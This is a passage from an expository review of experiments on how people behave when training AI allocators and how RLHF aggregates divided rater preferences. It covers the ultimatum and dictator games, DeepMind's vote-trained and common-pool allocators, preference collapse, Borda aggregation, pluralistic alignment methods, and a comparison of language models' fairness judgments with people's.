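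Rejecting an offer cost participants very little. The highest unfair offer, $3, was worth 15 cents only if the computer drew that round for payment, so rejecting it cost about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less willing to train an AI for others if it cost them more. That seems likely, since responders generally reject fewer unfair offers when the sums are larger.

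The participants who trained an AI for strangers may also have hoped that strangers were training a fair one for them. TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the research, describes similar results in another version, where nobody in the study would meet the trained AI. Neither self-interest nor an exchange of favours explains this well, though participants could have imagined someone outside the study using the AI.

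Another possibility is that the reminders made people feel watched. The control group saw no picture of a webcam, so the experiments can't separate the effect of training an AI from the effect of feeling watched. A control group that saw the picture but read that no AI would learn from their choices would help settle this.

### After the training ends

Treiman, Ho and Kool's *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) reports five experiments with the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from WashU, the researchers' university. People again changed their choices to train the AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit from it.

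The researchers then invited participants to do the task again and told them that no AI would learn from their choices this time. People who had trained an AI in the first session kept up their changed behaviour. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit.

A habit is one explanation, but people had only about six minutes to form it in the earlier version of the task. They may also have remembered turning down low offers and wanted to be consistent, or decided during the first session that such offers were unacceptable. In either case, people who have trained an AI may no longer respond like people who never have, which matters for companies that hire the same raters repeatedly.

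### Intuition or calculation

In these experiments, a participant who expected to meet the AI could gain by being strict. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) reversed that incentive in three further experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* Participants were still responders, but some now trained an AI responder that would answer proposals they or other participants made in a later session.

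Suppose Ana gets an offer of $2 out of $10. If she accepts, she gets $2 and the AI learns to accept low offers, so when she makes the proposals in a later session, she can offer it $2 and keep $8. If she rejects the offer, she gets nothing and teaches the AI to reject her low offers. Someone who wanted only money would therefore accept, because accepting earns more in both sessions.

Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, had already told WashU that participants in the 2024 study "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and that the experiment may just have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

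The result is evidence against the idea that people were planning to earn more later. But a person can think carefully and still reject the $2 because she believes that an AI should not accept unfair treatment on anyone's behalf, so the most profitable choice isn't necessarily the deliberate one.

### Training an algorithm to divide money

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, studied people who divide money themselves instead of responding to offers. In the summer of 2020, 322 students from Goethe University Frankfurt took part online in pairs, each with a dictator, who divided the money, and a recipient. Both had earned the money by completing the same five tedious tasks.

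Each dictator made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points. One option, which the researchers call selfish, always gave the dictator at least as much as the other option did. In an invented example, the selfish option gives the dictator 800 points and the recipient 300, while the other gives the dictator 600 and the recipient 700. A hundred points were worth €1.

A machine-learning algorithm then used the 30 choices to predict what the dictator would do in a 31st case, and its prediction decided how the pair divided the points. The researchers paid for this case and for one of the first 30, chosen at random, so the prediction counted as much toward payment as the 30 choices combined. In a later check, the algorithm correctly predicted about 82% of choices it had not learned from, so a dictator who chose selfishly would usually get a selfish prediction.

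All the dictators knew this before they started. The groups differed in who else the algorithm would affect and in whether a dictator might end up with a recipient's share. The last column covers only choices where the selfish option was better for the dictator and worse for the recipient.

| What the algorithm would do | Dictators | Selfish option, all choices | Selfish option, conflicting interests |
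|---|---|---|---|
| Decide for the dictator's own pair | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| Also help to decide for a future pair | 34 | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| The same, and the dictator also gets half of the future dictator's pay | 30 | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, but with a 50% chance of getting half of the future recipient's pay instead | 31 | 58.7% | 48.4% |
| Decide for the dictator's own pair, with a 50% chance that the two swap payments | 32 | 63.9% | 58.2% |

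Knowing that the algorithm would affect strangers made no detectable difference to how selfish dictators were. They became clearly less selfish only when they might receive half of a future recipient's pay, and so could lose money by training the algorithm to favour dictators. A possible swap within their own pair had a weaker effect, which could be due to chance.

Klockmann and colleagues argue that self-interest can't fully explain why dictators put more weight on the recipient's payoff. A purely selfish dictator should give it about 10% of the weight, because she might get a future recipient's pay. The estimated weight rose by 29 percentage points when the dictator had less than the recipient and by 16 when she had more. However, the estimates are imprecise enough that the 16-point increase might be no larger than self-interest predicts.

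Dictators in the last group in the table had more to lose from a selfish algorithm than those in the second-to-last group, since the recipient's payoff made up 25% of their expected earnings. They still chose the selfish option more often. This suggests that dictators think about other people once the algorithm could also hurt them, but the difference is only weakly significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

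Dictators who might get a recipient's pay were also more willing to help recipients who already had more than they did, so less selfish choices were not always more equal. These dictators chose the selfish option in only about a quarter of cases where the alternative gave the pair more in total. They therefore taught the algorithm, in part, to raise the total even when the dictator ended up behind.

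### One source among many

These dictators were the main or only source of the algorithm's training data, but most people whose choices train an AI are among many who do. In a companion paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2022), Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval varied how much of the training data each dictator supplied. They used the same 30 choices and, for comparison, the same group of 34 sole trainers.

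| Dictator's part in the training data | Dictators | Selfish option, all choices | Selfish option, conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, for their own pair | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| All of it, for another pair only | 30 | 70.9% | 68.5% |
| Half of it, with one other dictator | 34 | 77.3% | 80.1% |
| 1% of it, with 99 other dictators | 29 | 79.2% | 80.3% |

Dictators chose more selfishly when other people's choices also trained the AI. Sharing the training with one person had about the same effect as sharing it with 99, so the effect can't be explained simply by each choice having less influence in a larger group.

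A dictator who supplies 1% of the data also has little influence on her own payment in the 31st case, so she might take more in the first 30 to make up for it. The second row helps to rule this out, because those dictators had no influence on what an algorithm would give them, yet they were no more selfish than the ones who trained it for their own pair. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that a shared dataset lets people feel less responsible for what the algorithm does.

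They also asked dictators who were not sole trainers for their own pair to guess what the algorithm would choose in three other cases. Those who expected it to choose more selfishly had chosen more selfishly themselves. The link was strongest among dictators who trained an algorithm only for another pair, and it was not significant among those who supplied 1% of the data. People with so little influence apparently didn't need to believe that others were selfish to be selfish themselves. But these are correlations, and selfish people may assume that others are like them.

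The groups were small, and the evidence for an effect weakens somewhat when the analysis adjusts for field of study and other characteristics. Both comparisons use the same 34 sole trainers, so if those trainers were unusually generous, both effects would be exaggerated. It seems unlikely that they were, since three other groups across the two papers chose the selfish option 71% to 73% of the time.

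Klockmann and colleagues point out that collecting data from many people makes the training more democratic but may also make each person's contribution more selfish. This effect should be weaker for paid raters who compare a language model's outputs for RLHF, because they usually have no share of their own to increase. They may instead take less care over each comparison, but these experiments did not test that.

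### Whether the two sets of results conflict

Treiman's participants gave up money to make an AI fairer to strangers, while Klockmann's dictators seemed not to care that strangers would face the algorithm they trained. The results differ mainly because the studies made different comparisons. Treiman and colleagues compared people who were training an AI with people who were not. All of Klockmann's dictators were training an algorithm, so those who trained it alone might have been more generous than they would have been if they had not been training one.

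The two sets of experiments had similar results where they made the same comparison. In both, it made little difference whether the AI would affect the people who trained it or only others.

The roles also differed. A responder who is offered $2 out of $10 is treated unfairly herself, and by rejecting the offer she defends people in her own position. A dictator who wants to train a fair algorithm has to give up some of her own advantage for someone in a different position. Dictators in Klockmann's study became less selfish when they might end up with a recipient's pay, which put them partly in the responder's place.

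This explanation fits the 2025 experiments less well if it depends on the role people expect to have later. Participants who expected to make proposals to the AI still rejected unfair offers, even though a strict AI would cost them money. But they were responders when they rejected those offers, so people's role during training may matter more than their role afterwards.

An experiment could test this by adding a group of dictators who know nothing about any training. If the dictators who train an algorithm were no more generous than this group, the effect in Treiman's experiments would probably depend on people being offered an unfair share. Researchers could also repeat Treiman's experiments and tell some responders that they supply only 1% of the training data. If responders reject unfair offers to teach the AI, they should reject fewer when their choices have little effect on it.

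### What the feedback records

These results suggest that people's feedback may reflect what they want an AI to do rather than what they would do or accept themselves. Suppose the cluster's agent divides 100 hours with Ana alone and tries to keep as many as it can. The acceptance rates below are invented.

| | Ana isn't training the agent | Ana is training the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she accepts 30 hours | 80% | 60% |
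| Hours the agent expects to keep if it offers 30 | 56 | 42 |
| Hours the agent expects to keep if it offers 50, which she always accepts | 50 | 50 |

An agent that learned from Ana's ordinary choices would offer her 30 hours. One that learned from the choices she made as a trainer would offer her 50. If she then went back to her ordinary behaviour, the second agent's estimate of what she accepts would be wrong, and its operator would get six fewer hours on average than with the first agent. But Ana would get 50 hours instead of an average of 24, and no hours would be lost to a veto.

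If developers want to know how an AI should divide resources, the stricter choices people make when they know they are training it may be more useful than their usual ones. People often accept a low offer because they need what little it contains, and an agent that learns from those choices will learn the smallest offer people will accept. When people know the agent is learning from them, they have a reason to consider how it should treat others as well as their own immediate needs.

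The same answers would mislead an agent that predicts what people will accept, or that accepts and rejects offers for them. If Ana's own agent learned from her choices as a trainer, it would sometimes turn down 30 hours that she would gladly have taken. The AI in the 2025 experiments was also a responder, and Treiman and colleagues describe people's choices in those experiments as biases that make it harder to build an AI that decides optimally.

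People can also use the training to get more than a fair share. Ana could veto 45 hours, which she considers fair, hoping the agent will learn to offer her 60. Lauren Treiman told WashU that participants' apparent wish for fairness was encouraging, but that "other people might have different agendas". What people try to teach the AI may also depend on how they think it learns. Treiman and colleagues expect that people would reject more offers if they knew the AI was trying to maximise its own reward.

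Developers could estimate the difference by showing the same divisions to people who know an AI will learn from their answers and to people who know no AI will. The second group should include only people who have never trained an AI, given how long the effect lasted in the 2024 experiments.

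## Allocation rules trained on people's votes

Voting gives people a more direct way to influence an allocator than rejecting offers, which is how Treiman's participants trained an AI. People try two rules for dividing the same money and vote for the one they want to keep, and developers train a rule to win as many of these votes as possible. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tested this approach at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with players recruited online in the United Kingdom and the United States.

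### The game and its simulated voters

The game is a public goods game for four players. In every round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount (2, 4, 6 or 8 coins, or 10 in groups without inequality). Contributions to the common fund are multiplied by 1.6, and a rule then divides the whole fund among the players.

Each group played ten practice rounds with equal division, then ten rounds under each of two rules, which the players knew only as "referees". They then voted for the referee they preferred. Each rule's chance of being used in four final rounds, also played for money, matched its share of the votes, so a rule with three of the four votes had a 75% chance. Players therefore had no reason to vote for a rule they liked less.

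Koster and colleagues trained their own rule in five steps:

1. They collected about 4,000 records of people playing the game under various rules.
2. They fitted neural networks to these records, so that each network predicted how many coins a player would contribute next, given what everyone had received and contributed so far.
3. They gave these simulated players a formula for voting.
4. They had another network, the allocator, divide the fund in simulated games and compete for votes with a rival rule. They adjusted the allocator 10,000 times to raise its expected number of votes, using 512 pairs of games each time.
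5. They tested the result on new people, added the new data to the old and repeated the process.

The voting formula does much the same job as a reward model does for a language model, since it predicts what people will choose. For each rule, let S be the sum over ten rounds of a player's payout from the fund divided by her endowment. The probability that she votes for rule A over rule B is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × (S_A − S_B)))

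Suppose a player has 4 coins, and A pays her one coin more in total than B does. The difference in S is 0.25, and she votes for A with a probability of 59%. If she has 10 coins, the same extra coin changes the difference in S to only 0.1, and the probability is 53%.

Koster and colleagues chose this formula because payouts relative to endowment had best predicted how people voted in pilot games. Under this formula, a rule can gain simulated votes by moving a coin from the rich player to a single poorer one. The simulated voters also respond only to their own payouts, not to how a rule treats others. If the trained rule appeals to people's sense of fairness, that is because the rule that served voters' self-interest in this game also happened to be fair.

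### One round under four rules

The allocator competed against three hand-written rules. Equal division gives everyone a quarter of the fund. Division by contribution, which the researchers call "libertarian", returns 1.6 coins for every coin a player put in. The third rule, "liberal egalitarian", divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their own endowment that each player contributed. If ρᵢ is player i's fraction, player i gets ρᵢ / (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + ρ₄) of the fund. Someone who gives 4 of her 4 coins therefore gets as much as someone who gives 10 of 10.

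The trained allocator is a neural network rather than a formula, but it had no memory of earlier rounds, so the researchers could plot what it paid for each combination of contributions. It broadly followed the third rule, except that it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their endowment. A rough imitation would pay players in proportion to how far the fraction they contributed exceeds one half, and pay nothing to anyone below that.

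Suppose the rich player contributes 4 of her 10 coins and the other three, who have 4 coins each, contribute 4, 3 and 1. The 12 coins grow to 19.2. The table shows how many coins each player has at the end of the round, including any they kept.

| Player | Contributed | Equal | By contribution | By fraction of endowment | Imitation of the trained rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich player | 4 of 10 | 10.8 | 12.4 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
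| First poorer player | 4 of 4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 12.8 |
| Second poorer player | 3 of 4 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Third poorer player | 1 of 4 | 7.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Equal division leaves the most generous player with the least, while division by contribution preserves the rich player's advantage. The imitation takes the most from the rich player, but it also gives her the strongest incentive to contribute more. If she contributed all 10 coins, the fund would grow to 28.8. Under the imitation she would get 11.5, which is 1.5 more than if she had kept her coins. Under division by fraction of endowment she would get 9.6 and lose by contributing.

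In an experiment with 756 people, players reacted to these incentives. The rich player's contributions fell over the ten rounds under equal division and rose under division by contribution. When division depended on the fraction of their endowment each player contributed, the poorer players soon contributed more, but the rich player did not.

### How people voted

| Rival to the trained rule | Votes for the trained rule |
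|---|---|
| Equal division | 66% (513 of 776) |
| Division by contribution | 61% (450 of 740) |
| Division by fraction of endowment | 55% (951 of 1,744) |
| A rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 57% (421 of 736) |
| Human referees | 62% (of 244 voters) |

All five majorities are statistically significant. None of these referees kept any of the fund, so the votes can't be used to estimate how much an allocator could take for itself before people voted it out. The players also didn't know that an AI had designed one of the rules. Koster and colleagues note that people might have preferred a human referee if they had known.

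The trained rule's narrowest win was against division by fraction of endowment, and its share of the vote depended on how unequal the players were. It won 64.5% of the votes when everyone had 10 coins and 54.5% when the poorer players had 8 or 6. In the most unequal groups it got 47.4%, which is not reliably different from a tie.

The rich player's incentives may explain this. If all four players contribute everything, both rules give each of them a quarter of the fund. If the three poorer players have t coins each, the rich player gets back 0.4 × (10 + 3t) for her 10 coins, which is more than 10 only if t is greater than 5. When the others have 4 coins or 2, she does better by keeping hers, so the threat of getting nothing back from the fund gives her little reason to contribute.

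Koster and colleagues used the fourth rival to test whether the human data had been necessary. They trained it in the same way, but on simulated players who learned to maximise their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, it paid mainly the three poorer players and gave little to the rich one. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less, including the poorer players. When endowments were equal, it did about as well as the rule trained on human data.

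The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They were reluctant to pay the rich player as little as the trained rule did, and they gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had. They lost to the rule even though they could take a player's past behaviour into account and it could not.

### Whether a majority can take the minority's share

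In every unequal group, three of the four players were poorer than the fourth, so a rule could win votes simply by taking the rich player's coins. This raises the objection that training on votes makes the majority's wishes the allocator's goal and gives the minority no protection.

In the investment game, the rich player can protect herself by refusing to contribute. Suppose she has 10 coins, the other three have 6 each, and everyone contributes everything. The fund grows to 44.8 coins, and an equal share is 11.2. If the poorer players take the whole fund, they get 14.9 each. Once the rich player stops contributing, the fund shrinks to 28.8 and they get 9.6 each. Over ten rounds, taking everything earns them more than equal shares only if she keeps contributing for more than three rounds. The rule trained on self-interested players failed for much the same reason.

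This protection disappears when the minority has little to withhold. Suppose three players have 10 coins each and the fourth has 2. If everyone contributes everything, dividing the fund by the fraction of their endowment each player contributed gives everyone 12.8 coins. If the three rich players share the fund among themselves and the poor player stops contributing, they still get 16 each. They lose little when she leaves, and they have three of the four votes. The experiment never tested this case, because it always had one rich player and three poorer ones. It also didn't test a minority that can't withdraw. If Ana had installed her machines in the cluster and couldn't take them back, Ben and the operator could vote to take her hours.

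Koster and colleagues reply that the problem is less acute for the question they studied, because they chose endowments to match real distributions of income, in which the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. They accept that the method could favour a majority over a minority if people used it more generally, and suggest changing the training goal to protect minorities, much as laws do. Their first point is convincing only if the minority is rich. Their suggestion is sound, but it requires someone to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly, which removes some of the method's appeal, since researchers were not supposed to have to choose the goal themselves.

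The training goal already offers some protection, because the allocator gets credit for every vote, not just for winning a majority. Once three simulated players are almost certain to vote for it, it can gain more only by winning the fourth player's vote. Another safeguard would be to have people vote before they know their endowments, as in the veil of ignorance experiments.

### Training without rival rules, and other limits

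The simulated players in this method learned from people who had played under other rules, but they have to predict how people will behave under a new one. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of the use of neural networks to design auctions, taxes and ways of sharing resources, calls this a paradox. Researchers need good models of people to train a good rule, but they can't collect the data for those models without the rule.

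One answer is to alternate between collecting data from people and training the allocator. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) started with an untrained allocator. People played the investment game twice under the same rule, so the two games differed only in how people behaved, and then voted for the game they preferred. The researchers fitted simulated players to these contributions and votes, trained the allocator to win more simulated votes than a copy of itself, and had new people play under the improved rule. Simulated players from early rounds of this process predicted later behaviour less and less well, which confirms that people change their behaviour when the rule changes.

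After seven rounds of training, the allocator had learned much the same rule as the earlier one, with about a quarter of the data. It also grew stricter with rich players who gave nothing. In groups where the poorer players had 8 coins and contributed only 2, such a player's share of the fund fell from 17% after the fourth round to 6% after the seventh. Because the new voting model used everyone's contributions and payouts, not just the voter's own, the similarity between the two rules shows that the strictness was not simply a product of the earlier voting formula.

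The evidence that people preferred the new rule is weaker. Tacchetti and colleagues describe it as more popular than strong rules devised by humans. But Balaguer and colleagues report that it won 54.3% of the votes against division by fraction of endowment, with a p-value just under 0.06, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. They also point out that the method is suitable only where it is safe to let people live under unfinished rules. That condition holds when a few coins are at stake, but not when people's income is.

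Simulated players can also mislead when a whole group changes its behaviour at once, because a model that imitates people from before the change won't predict it. Tacchetti and colleagues compare this kind of change to the telephone, which spread suddenly once enough people had one. Models that assume self-interest can lead to policies that real voters would probably reject. In one study the review describes, an AI that set taxes for simulated workers chose marginal rates above 50% for everyone and up to 80% for people on low incomes.

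The review also warns that people may behave strategically if they know their behaviour will train a rule. For example, voters could favour a rule they don't expect to live under to influence the final one. Tacchetti and colleagues add that votes leave out the discussion through which people in a democracy often change their minds. They describe the field as still largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

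### A stock that can run out

In the common-pool game, an allocator that divides the shared pool badly can empty it. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained their allocator for this game on the players' total earnings rather than on votes.

An example round from the players' instructions shows the difficulty. The pool holds 200 units, and each of the four players gets 50. Two players return nothing, one returns 14 and one returns 28. These 42 units grow by a factor of 1.4, so the next round starts with 58.8. Equal division then gives everyone 14.7 units, including the two who returned nothing. Division by contribution gives 19.6 to the player who returned 14 and 39.2 to the player who returned 28. The other two get nothing and can never rejoin the game.

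The trained allocator also cut off players who returned too little, but usually for only about one to five rounds. It then made them a generous offer, which gave them enough to start returning units again. The table compares it with three fixed rules, each played by 40 groups.

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
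| Half equal, half by contribution | 30% | 30% |
| By contribution | 60% | 0% |
| Trained allocator | 65% | Probably 55% |

The last figure is uncertain. The paper gives it as 55% "of these", meaning the 26 games that lasted, but 55% of 26 is not a whole number, while 55% of all 40 games is 22. If the correct count is about 14 of the 26, the figure is 35% of all 40 games, and the allocator was only slightly better than the half-and-half rule at keeping everyone in the game.

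The trained rule has a clearer advantage in earnings. Koster and colleagues report that players took home about 150% more in total under it than under division by contribution, the best of the fixed rules. Their earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient (0 if everyone earns the same, close to 1 if one person earns nearly everything) of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. Equal division produced an even lower coefficient, but mainly because the pool collapsed and nobody earned much.

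The allocator was stricter when the pool was low and divided more equally when it was full. To check that the size of the pool caused this, Koster and colleagues gave the allocator false pool sizes in simulated games. When they entered a tenth of the true amount, the allocator's offers were much like those under division by contribution. When they exaggerated the amount, its offers became more equal.

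### A rule that players could understand

From these patterns, the researchers built a simpler rule. If the pool holds R units and player i returned cᵢ in the last round, her offer is:

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄), where w = (R/200)²²

The first part is an equal share and the second is a share by contribution. The researchers chose an exponent of 22 because it gave simulated players the highest earnings. This exponent keeps w close to zero until the pool is nearly full. A player who returned nothing gets 50 units from a full pool of 200, about 15 from a pool of 190, about 4 from a pool of 180 and less than a tenth of a unit from a pool of 150. Waiting until the pool is nearly full is useful because players who re-enter with a tiny offer can't return enough to stay in.

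In a second experiment, the simple rule and the trained allocator produced similar total earnings, both higher than under division by contribution. The simple rule also left earnings more equal than the other two did. The simulated players had predicted this even though their training included no games under the simple rule, so the paradox that worries Tacchetti and colleagues caused little trouble here.

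The researchers then trained a new allocator on more data and compared it with the simple rule in 80 games each. The new allocator produced higher earnings but less equality. In another experiment, groups played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the new allocator and fell under division by contribution. People evidently needed time to learn how to respond to the new allocator. All the players came from the United Kingdom and the United States, and the researchers collected no demographic data, so the results can't show whether other groups would respond the same way.

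Players rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand than the new allocator, and were more willing to play under it again. An allocator that maximises people's earnings is therefore not necessarily the one they consider fairest. Researchers could also use trained allocators without putting them in charge, by studying what a network has learned and turning it into a rule that people can read and argue about.

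The reason players preferred the simple rule is less clear. They read that its manager would give to everyone when the pool was full and favour those who had returned most when it was low. All they read about the trained allocator was that it aimed to make all players as much money as possible. Some of the difference in ratings may come from these explanations rather than from the divisions. The researchers could test this by giving both groups the same vague description.

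Players may also have disliked how the allocator behaved. The simple rule cut players off after they returned little or nothing, but Koster and colleagues found that the trained allocators sometimes cut off players who had just returned a sizeable amount. Someone who returns most of her units and then gets nothing for three rounds has good reason to call that unfair, even if the group earns more.

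## Turning fairness judgments into a reward for language models

Koster and colleagues' players had tried both rules before they voted, whereas raters in RLHF usually just read two answers and pick one. The reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and training the language model on those scores can make it almost always give the kind of answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred.

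### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose raters compare two plans for the cluster's 100 hours, and 60% prefer the equal division to the division by contribution. Developers usually fit rewards to such choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

P is the fraction of raters who choose plan A, and r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two plans. The formula depends only on the gap r_A − r_B, and it predicts an even split when the gap is zero. Solving for the gap gives ln(P / (1 − P)), which is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 when P is 0.6.

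The developers then train the model to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the model's probabilities of giving each answer before this training, and π is its probabilities afterwards. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities have moved, and is zero if they haven't changed. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving, which discourages the model from drifting into strange text that happens to earn a high reward. The best π multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one.

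If the model starts at even odds and β is 0.1, the odds of choosing equality become e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1, so the model chooses equality 98.3% of the time. The next table, which uses a reward of zero for division by contribution, shows why this share doesn't stop at 60%.

| How often the model chooses equality | Average reward | KL penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.203 | 0 | 0.203 |
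| 60% | 0.243 | 0.002 | 0.241 |
| 98.3% | 0.399 | 0.061 | 0.338 |
| 100% | 0.405 | 0.069 | 0.336 |

The model gets no reward for matching the raters. Each extra choice of equality adds a little reward, and the penalty is too small to stop the model from shifting toward equality until it almost never chooses the other plan. With β at 1, the model would choose equality 60% of the time, but only because it started at even odds. If it had initially chosen equality 1% of the time, training with a β of 0.1 would raise that to 37%. In practice, training may also stop before it reaches the best possible π.

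*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this narrowing preference collapse. The reward still reflects the 40%, since a unanimous vote would have produced a much larger gap, but the trained model's answers hardly do. Some information is lost even earlier, because a gap of 0.405 could mean that every rater leans slightly towards equality, or that 60% are certain that equality is right and 40% are equally certain that it is wrong.

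### The voting rule inside the reward

Adding a third plan can reverse the result. Suppose the two existing plans divide the hours equally or by the machines each party supplied, and the third divides them by how much electricity each party paid for. The 60 raters who favour equality rank the equal plan first, the machine plan second and the electricity plan last. The other 40 rank the machine plan first, the electricity plan second and the equal plan last. Raters compare every pair of plans equally often.

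Dividing equally wins 60% of its comparisons. Dividing by machines wins 40% of the time against dividing equally and always against dividing by electricity, for an average of 70%. The fitted reward is therefore highest for dividing by machines, by about 0.31. With a β of 0.1 and equal starting chances, the trained model divides by machines about 95% of the time, although most raters prefer equality.

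*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters hold different views, standard RLHF implicitly combines their preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. The proof covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the training data, such as which standard of fairness they hold.

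Raters can therefore gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 supporters of equality pretended to prefer electricity to machines, machines would win only 40% of their comparisons and equality would come first. Strategic answers are a realistic worry because Treiman's participants rejected more offers when they knew an AI was learning from them.

### Keeping disagreement visible

Distributional preference learning replaces each output's single reward with an estimated distribution of scores. Division by contribution might then have one cluster of low scores and another of high ones, from which developers could see that raters disagree. In experiments with chatbots, the method detected hidden context in the data and made the trained models less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Those experiments didn't involve dividing resources. Developers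 would also still have to decide what the agent should do when people disagree.

Pairwise choices alone may not reveal how far people's scores spread. In a common version of the method, each output's scores follow a bell curve with its own average and spread. A 60% vote fits a small difference in averages with little spread just as well as a difference and spread that are both ten times as large. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse labels of each output's quality, which determine the scale. For the cluster, developers could ask raters whether each plan is acceptable as well as which one they prefer.

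Another approach learns different rewards for different people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a method called PAL, which borrows from models that political scientists use to place voters. In a simple version, each rater would have a point on a line that runs from dividing strictly equally to dividing strictly by contribution, and would prefer the plan closer to that point. Such methods can estimate a new rater's position from a few answers because all raters share the same line. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists at least seven other methods from 2026, including one that maps demographic groups to values and another that uses group decision-making. Demographic labels will help only if the groups differ in how they judge divisions, and the comparisons between countries show that these differences depend on the case.

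*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) gives each group its own reward and trains one model to serve the worst-served group as well as possible:

maximise [the smallest F_u(π) over all groups u] − β × KL(π, π₀)

F_u(π) is the average reward that group u's own reward model gives to the language model's answers. Suppose a compromise halfway between equality and contribution gives the agent's job 26⅔ hours, Ana 41⅔ and Ben 31⅔. Each group of raters scores its favourite plan at 1, the compromise at 0.7 and the other group's favourite at 0. The table uses these invented scores, a β of 0.1 and equal starting chances for the three plans.

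| Training method | Equality | Compromise | By contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry rewards from pairwise choices | 93% | 6% | Under 1% |
| Average score over all raters | 26% | 71% | 4% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 11% | 79% | 11% |

(Two rows add up to 101% because of rounding.) Averaging the scores also favours the compromise, so a rule that protects the minority isn't the only one that selects it. Pairwise choices don't favour the compromise because they record that 60 people prefer equality to it, but not that those people would be nearly as happy with either.

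MaxMin-RLHF ignores the size of each group, which is both its attraction and its main weakness. If 1% of raters worked for the operator and wanted the agent to keep 60 hours, the method would protect their reward as much as any other group's. It also protects groups of raters rather than recipients. Here the smaller group wants to give Ana half of the hours, so protecting that group doesn't help whoever gets the least.

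Group sizes affect the result when a method multiplies the groups' rewards together. *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) mentions two such attempts to represent raters proportionally. If equality and contribution were the only options, every rater counted once, and there were no KL penalty, the product would be largest when the model chose equality 60% of the time.

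A model that behaved like this would have what *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) calls distributional pluralism, because its answers would match how views are distributed in the population. The paper also describes Overton pluralism, which presents a range of reasonable answers, and steerable pluralism, which lets someone choose the perspective. Presenting several answers may be ideal for a chatbot that gives advice on dividing an inheritance. But the cluster's agent has to settle on one division, and Ana might object if her hours depended on a weighted draw. She would have more reason to accept a steerable agent, as long as the operator wasn't the only one steering it.

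These methods need information that developers often lack. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that even finding the policy with the highest average reward can require knowing which rater, or which type of rater, gave each answer.

### How closely models match people's verdicts

Han and colleagues tested how closely existing models' judgments of fairness match people's. They gave each model the pirate questions that 150 people had answered, in the same order and with the same information, and compared each answer with the corresponding person's. The table combines all versions of the task and shows the percentage of each kind of division that people and models judged fair.

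| Rater | Envy-free | Proportional | Proportional up to one good | Maximin share | EF1 | Agreement with matched human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81 | 66 | 48 | 46 | 39 | – |
| Phi-4-14B | 97 | 64 | 21 | 19 | 22 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 82 | 58 | 42 | 42 | 34 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 55 | 9 | 7 | 15 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 100 | 47 | Under 1 | Under 1 | 4 | 61% |
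| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 48 | Under 1 | Under 1 | 5 | 60% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 74 | 41 | 15 | 12 | 20 | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 53 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 55% |

Most models separated acceptable from unacceptable divisions much more sharply than people did. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model, accepted every envy-free division and almost none that met only a relaxed standard. More capable models did not match people's judgments more closely, and the best match was Phi-4, a small model.

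People disagreed with each other, so no model could have agreed with all of them, and agreement of 55% to 67% should be read with that in mind. Han and colleagues also checked how often a model's most common answer to a question matched the most common human answer, and found rates of 60% to 82%. That comparison is noisy because each question had only about four human answers (1,500 answers across 372 questions), so one person could often change which answer was the most common.

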